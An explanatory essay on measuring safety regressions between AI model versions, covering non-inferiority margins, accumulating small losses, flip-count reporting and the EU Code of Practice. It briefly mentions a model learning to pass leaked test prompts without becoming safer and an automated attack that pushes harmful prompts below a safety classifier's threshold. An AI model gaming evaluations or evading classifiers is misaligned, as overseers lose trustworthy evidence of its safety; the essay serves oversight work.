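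Controls can also expose a margin that is too wide. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text through a model's subnetworks by measuring the model's prediction error, or loss. It included one router known to be different, whose loss was lower than that of the best other router by 0.025 to 0.041 (90% interval). The test correctly did not declare this router equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but it would have with the paper's widest margin, 0.05.

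### How small losses accumulate

Suppose each of ten successive updates raises the unsafe rate by 0.9 points, and the developer compares each new version only with the one before it. With large enough evaluations, every update passes a test with a 1-point margin, but the unsafe rate rises from 4% to 13% over the ten updates.

Passing ten times with losses so close to the margin would take test sets of about 300,000 prompts each, for 80% power at a 4.8% flip rate. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. If each update adds 0.3 points to the unsafe rate and the developer tests it on 10,000 prompts, each update has a 94% chance of passing. The chance that all ten pass is more than half, and together they would raise the unsafe rate from 4% to 7%.

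Medical researchers call this "bio-creep". *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern that manufacturers test each generation of stents or heart valves only against the previous one. AI developers often test models in a similar way.

Some evidence suggests that bio-creep is avoidable. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated sequences of ten non-inferiority trials that followed one placebo-controlled trial. Ineffective drugs were rarely approved unless the comparison drug's own effect changed between trials, for instance because fewer of the later patients responded to any treatment. But the simulated researchers had two safeguards that a developer lacks when comparing each version only with the last one: they usually compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect, and they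 estimated every drug's effect relative to the original placebo.

The remedy is to keep a fixed reference version and test every update against it as well as against the current version. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. In the example with 0.3-point losses, a 1-point margin against the fixed reference would give the second update a 57% chance of passing, the third 12% and the fourth less than 1%. (This assumes that the flip rate stays at 4.8%. It will probably grow as the versions diverge, so the developer will need more prompts.)

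*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of prompts and fresh ones. However, it measures drift as the share of prompts whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. Small drift values across ten updates can look harmless even when all the changes go in the same direction, so a developer would also need to calculate the net change from the reference version.

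To keep using a fixed reference, the developer has to be able to run the old version on new prompts and has to relabel its saved responses whenever the judge changes. If a later version is clearly safer, it should become the new reference. Otherwise, a subsequent update could undo the whole improvement and still pass. The developer should first confirm the improvement on new prompts, because unusually good scores may be partly due to chance.

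### Objections to margins

Critics say that margins are arbitrary. Drug companies complained that the FDA had defined its clinical margin "vaguely" and "subjectively" in its 2010 draft, and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version offered no new definition. The EMA acknowledged in its earlier guideline that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The choice of margin can also decide the result. In the routing study, 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all 10 were with 0.03. Researchers have an incentive to choose a wider margin because, as *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* observes, it avoids the time and cost of a huge trial.

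These are good reasons to fix the margin in advance, justify it publicly and let someone other than the developer challenge it. They are weak reasons to go back to significance tests, which also tolerate some worsening, but without anyone choosing how much. At a 4.8% flip rate, a measured rise of up to 1.4 points counts as "no significant change" with 1,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, the limit is 3.0 points, so a developer who tests less can overlook a larger regression. Standards such as "similarly safe or safer", used in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also need a margin before anyone can test them.

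Readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own if the developer publishes the confidence interval. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) claims equivalence only where it had set a 2-point margin beforehand. For an experiment with no margin, it describes intervals that include zero as showing no detectable effect.

A more serious objection is that a margin allows harm. A 1-point margin allows up to 10,000 more unsafe responses per million requests like those in the test. Critics cited in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* also warn that successive trials may accept smaller and smaller benefits.

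Comparing each version with a fixed reference limits how far small regressions can add up, but the objection that a margin allows some harm is still partly right. A margin of zero would avoid this, but an update could then pass only by being measurably safer, so most harmless updates would fail, including some that fix other faults. Meeting a margin also need not settle whether to release an update. The EMA says it does not automatically lead to approval, because regulators still weigh all the benefits and risks. If an evaluation finds a real regression within the margin, the developer should still disclose it and try to fix it.

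For the most serious harms, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, any acceptable margin may be too small for a feasible evaluation to test. The developer should then say that the evaluation can't show that the new version is no worse, and base the decision on other evidence, such as whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how well separate safeguards block its responses.

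## How to state what a null result rules out

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-prompt example writes, "We found no statistically significant change in safety." This is true for the 48-flip result, but readers can't tell from it that the unsafe rate may have risen by 2.6 points, or that the model got worse on self-harm. A better report gives the counts and the largest regression consistent with the data.

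### What a "no effect" claim should give

The table below lists what readers need, with entries for the example. (The entries for the setup, the prompts' source, the planned minimum detectable effect, the judge and the rerun are illustrative.)

| What to report | The example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and serving setup | New weights; same instructions, temperature, software and batch size | Any other difference could have caused the change |
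| Prompts and their source | 1,000 harmful requests written by specialists, with no rewordings of the same request | The result applies only to requests like these |
| Responses per prompt | One from each version | Repeats reduce noise but don't count as new prompts |
| Flips | 30 worsening, 18 improving; 22 prompts unsafe under both versions | Readers can repeat the test and see which way labels moved |
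| Net change | +1.2 points, 95% interval −0.2 to +2.6 | The interval shows which changes the data rule out |
| Planned minimum detectable effect (MDE) | 2.0 points, assuming that 5% of labels flip | It shows whether the evaluation was large enough for its purpose |
| Margin | 1 point, set before the run; not met | It shows how much worsening the developer would accept |
| Results by category | Self-harm: 16 worsening, 2 improving, +7.0 points, interval 1.2 to 12.8 after Bonferroni correction for ten categories. Other nine: 14 worsening, 16 improving, none significant | Opposite changes can cancel in the total |
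| Judge errors | Reviewers confirmed all 48 flips and found no missed unsafe responses on 300 other prompts | Wrong labels can hide a regression or create one |
| Rerun of the old version | 30 flips: 16 worsening, 14 improving | It shows how many labels flip without an update |
| Missing labels | None | The missing responses may be the worst ones |

The flip counts are the most useful entry. A reader can combine them with the number of prompts and the number of shared failures to calculate both unsafe rates, the interval and any version of McNemar's test. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two versions' scores. For yes/no labels, this provides the same information if the report also gives both unsafe rates and the number of prompts. The correlation is 0.46 for the 48-flip result and 0.78 for the 20-flip result, although their unsafe rates are identical.

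Three entries need cautions. Without the correction, the self-harm interval would run from 3.0 to 11.0 points, but a developer who corrects the p-value should also widen the interval. The other nine categories have about 89 prompts each, so after the correction the evaluation would detect a 10-point rise in one of them only about half the time. This makes "none significant" weak evidence about any one category. Human reviewers found no missed unsafe responses on 300 prompts, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with misses on up to 1% of the 952 prompts whose labels didn't flip, or about ten prompts, which is almost as many as the net change of 12.

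A summary has no room for all this, but it can still give the main result:

> On 1,000 harmful requests, the unsafe rate rose from 4.0% to 5.2%. The 1.2-point rise was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.2 to +2.6), but we cannot rule out a rise above our 1-point limit. On self-harm requests, the unsafe rate rose by 7 points (interval 1 to 13, corrected for testing ten categories).

If 245 of 10,000 prompts flipped for the worse and 235 flipped for the better, the developer could make a stronger claim: "We can rule out a rise of more than 0.5 points on requests like these."

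Kaur proposes a similar template for safety tests that find no harm, which a laboratory would complete once per harm category for each model. It adds useful entries for the result of a positive control and for the "claim licensed", meaning the strongest conclusion the design supports. If a harm is too rare to test affordably, the laboratory would say so under "claim licensed" and name the other evidence it relies on.

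### Papers that state their sensitivity

Some papers already report null results this way. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied models that train on their own output. A test with 10 harmful requests seemed to show the refusal rate falling by 10 points, in line with earlier reports that such training erodes safety. The effect disappeared with 50 requests, each run four times. The paper concluded only that any change was smaller than roughly 11 points. That range includes no change, but it also includes changes large enough to matter, such as the 10-point fall in the smaller test. The paper also warns that its scoring looked for refusal phrases, so it would count a polite deflection as compliance.

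*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tested how closely language models follow a standard theory of rational choice. It found an effect for GPT-4o on two tasks but none for Claude on the same tasks. It calls the Claude results "inconclusive nulls", reports a minimum detectable effect (MDE) for them, and says that its method can't certify the absence of an effect.

Researchers can also respond to an inconclusive null result by collecting more data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested whether an automated attack lowered the scores that 20 models gave to harmful prompts. With 20 prompts, the average change was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the minimum detectable effect (MDE) was 0.253. The paper reported that this test was too weak and increased the number of prompts to 49. With the larger set, it found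 16 of the 20 models equivalent within ±0.15 and 19 within ±0.20. Reporting both margins shows readers how much the result depends on the margin chosen.

The same study shows why an equivalence claim also needs to report how many scores crossed the detection threshold. In 59 of 980 prompt-model combinations (6.0%), the attack pushed the score from above the threshold to below it, and most of these drops were large. The average barely moved because the other prompts were unaffected, but an attacker needs only the prompts that work.

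*JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, and treated differences below 0.02 as too small to matter. It discloses that this threshold was set after the first judge's results were known. An earlier version reported no effect on one task, factuality, based on three judges from a single company. The new version does not report a null for the task that now comes closest to one, because 13 of its 24 results are "underpowered".

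*JudgeSense* labels a result "underpowered" whenever the MDE is larger than the observed effect, so a result of exactly zero would get that label even with a million prompts. Comparing each interval with the 0.02 threshold would avoid this problem, because a large test with a result near zero could then support a claim of no meaningful difference.

*Capable but Careless*, a study of computer-using agents that leak private information, gives a separate minimum detectable effect (MDE) for each part of its design, up to 26.1 points for the kind of failure with the fewest cases. Its test of changes to how agents saw the screen had only 12 to 22 usable runs per condition, and it describes the results as "no detectable difference rather than equivalence". It also reports that two people who labelled a sample without seeing the automatic scores agreed closely with those scores (Cohen's kappa of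 0.89), and that a second judge gave the same verdict in 99.8% of cases.

The study published its working, so readers can check the 11.7-point MDE for its main comparisons. That figure matches a formula for comparing one group with a fixed value. For two separate groups of 117 cases, the MDE would be about 16 points. But all the agents faced the same cases, so a paired test would be more suitable, and its MDE would be close to 11.7 points if about a fifth of the outcomes flipped. A developer who publishes an MDE should therefore also give the formula and the assumed flip rate.

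### Releasing results prompt by prompt

Readers depend less on the developer's choice of statistics when they have the result for every prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page provides these results for a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. It marks 36,450 responses, from 81 models on 450 prompts, as correct or incorrect. Readers can compare any of the 3,240 pairs of models by counting the prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong, both overall and separately for harmless and unsafe requests.

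The data are limited as evidence about updates. The models ran without the standing instructions a product would normally include, and AIMS Lab lists the test as saturated, so it can do little to distinguish the best models. But the format would suit a developer's own evaluations. A file with a code number, a category and two labels for each prompt, without the prompt text, is enough to repeat every test in the table except the human review.

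A developer could meet the uncertainty requirements of two existing reporting standards by giving a separate confidence interval for each version, but readers would still not know how many labels had flipped. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. It gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs, so that outsiders can judge whether a difference between models is more than noise. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for an explanation of how a report includes uncertainty when it compares models or versions.

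### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In the European Union, a finding that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one can reduce a developer's duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules behind the Code from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter (reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) covers the most advanced models and large-scale risks such as loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with weapons. The chapter covers many everyday failures, including most of those in a typical set of harmful prompts, only if they contribute to such a risk.

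The chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that is already on the market or has been through a full risk assessment. If the new model has this status for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the status covers every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the limited conditions for publication because they reduce outside scrutiny.

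To claim the status, the developer has to meet three conditions:

- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on capability benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably produce a material increase in risk.

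Only the second condition requires a comparison of scores, and those scores measure what the model can do, not how often it responds unsafely. A developer could conveniently read "within a margin of error" as "not statistically significant". If 10% of answers flip, capability scores could then rise by 4.4 points on a benchmark with 200 questions and still meet the condition, but by only 0.6 points on one with 10,000. The word "negligible" suggests a stricter reading, in which the margin of error itself must be small, so the smaller benchmark would not qualify. The Code gives no number for either reading.

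A weaker refusal habit would fall under the third condition, which depends on what the developer knows, and a developer who tests less will usually know of fewer differences. The Code partly guards against this. Its second and third conditions both require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error. A developer could sensibly apply that margin by judging the update by the upper end of its confidence interval. For the 48-flip result, the developer would then have to consider a rise of 2.6 points, not 1.2. But the Code doesn't prescribe this method, a confidence level, or a maximum acceptable increase.

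Evaluations must have "internal validity". Statistical power appears only in the glossary, which lists large enough samples and measuring significance and power among the ways to show that validity. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask for a power calculation, but a developer could argue that it had shown validity in another way.

The AI Office receives more information than the public. The developer has to justify the "similarly safe or safer" status in writing, describe how the evaluations worked and how scores compare between versions, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a regulator understand a test, but they can't reveal a small regression. At an unsafe rate of 5.2%, the chance that none of the five is unsafe is 77%, compared with 82% at the old rate of 4.0%. The AI Office can ask for many more samples,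 and if it also asked for the flip counts, it could check the comparison itself.

The Code isn't explicit about whether a model that benefited from the reduced duties can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small losses could accumulate over successive versions. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

### The White House accord

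Six companies signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

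According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. None of these commitments covers statistical power, a margin or a way of comparing versions, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish.

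A company could still include the entries in the table among its January minimum standards, because rerunning safety evaluations after an update is a way of monitoring a model. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and they could adopt one format at those meetings. Without such a requirement, an auditor might confirm that a company runs its evaluations but not ask how large a regression they could miss.

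### Objections to fuller reporting

The first objection is that this reporting takes too much work. Most of the entries take almost none, since a developer who has labelled both versions' responses already has the flip counts. Kaur makes the same point about the proposed template, which requires only information that a laboratory has when it runs the evaluation. The rerun and the human review do take extra work. In the example, a rerun adds 1,000 responses to the original 2,000. Reviewing both responses on the 48 flipped prompts and 300 others takes about 700 labels, or 12 hours at a minute each. A large developer can manage that, though the work adds up over many evaluations. Detecting smaller regressions takes far more work, but a reporting standard doesn't require that, only an honest statement about the prompts the developer tested.

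Developers also have good reasons to keep test prompts private. If prompts leak into training data, a model can learn to pass the test without becoming safer, and some prompts contain working attacks. Publishing only counts avoids both problems, but attackers can still learn where to try from a report that a model got worse on a particular kind of weapon. For such categories, the developer could give the details to a regulator or auditor and publish only whether the model met its margin. The EU Code already makes this split, giving the AI Office the full report under confidentiality rules and letting public summaries omit details that would weaken safeguards.

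Exact figures can look more trustworthy than they are. The interval from −0.2 to +2.6 points accounts for the limited number of prompts, but not for a poor choice of prompts. For example, if self-harm requests made up 40% of real harmful requests instead of 20%, the average rise would be about 2.7 points, just outside the interval. *Capable but Careless* deals with this problem by telling readers to use its leak rates for ranking agents, because its cases are deliberately harder than ordinary use. A developer can also explain how its figures should be used, and publish the counts by category so that a customer with a different mix of users can recalculate the average. The recalculation can cover only categories that the prompt set includes.

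A duty to report regressions could discourage developers from looking for them. A company that discloses a 7-point rise on self-harm may look worse than a competitor that ran a smaller test and wrote "on par". The full statement reduces the reward for weak tests, because less data makes the interval wider. With 200 prompts and the same proportions of flips, the upper end of the interval would rise from 2.6 points to 4.2, even further above a 1-point margin. But this helps only if competitors have to publish the same information. A developer can also avoid bad news by leaving out a category, so it should not choose the categories alone.

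Outside auditors could deal with part of this problem if they had the results for every prompt. They could recount the flips, relabel a sample, regroup the prompts and check that the developer had set the margin before the run, then publish the counts without the prompts. They would also need authority to add their own prompts, since even complete results don't cover requests the developer left out.
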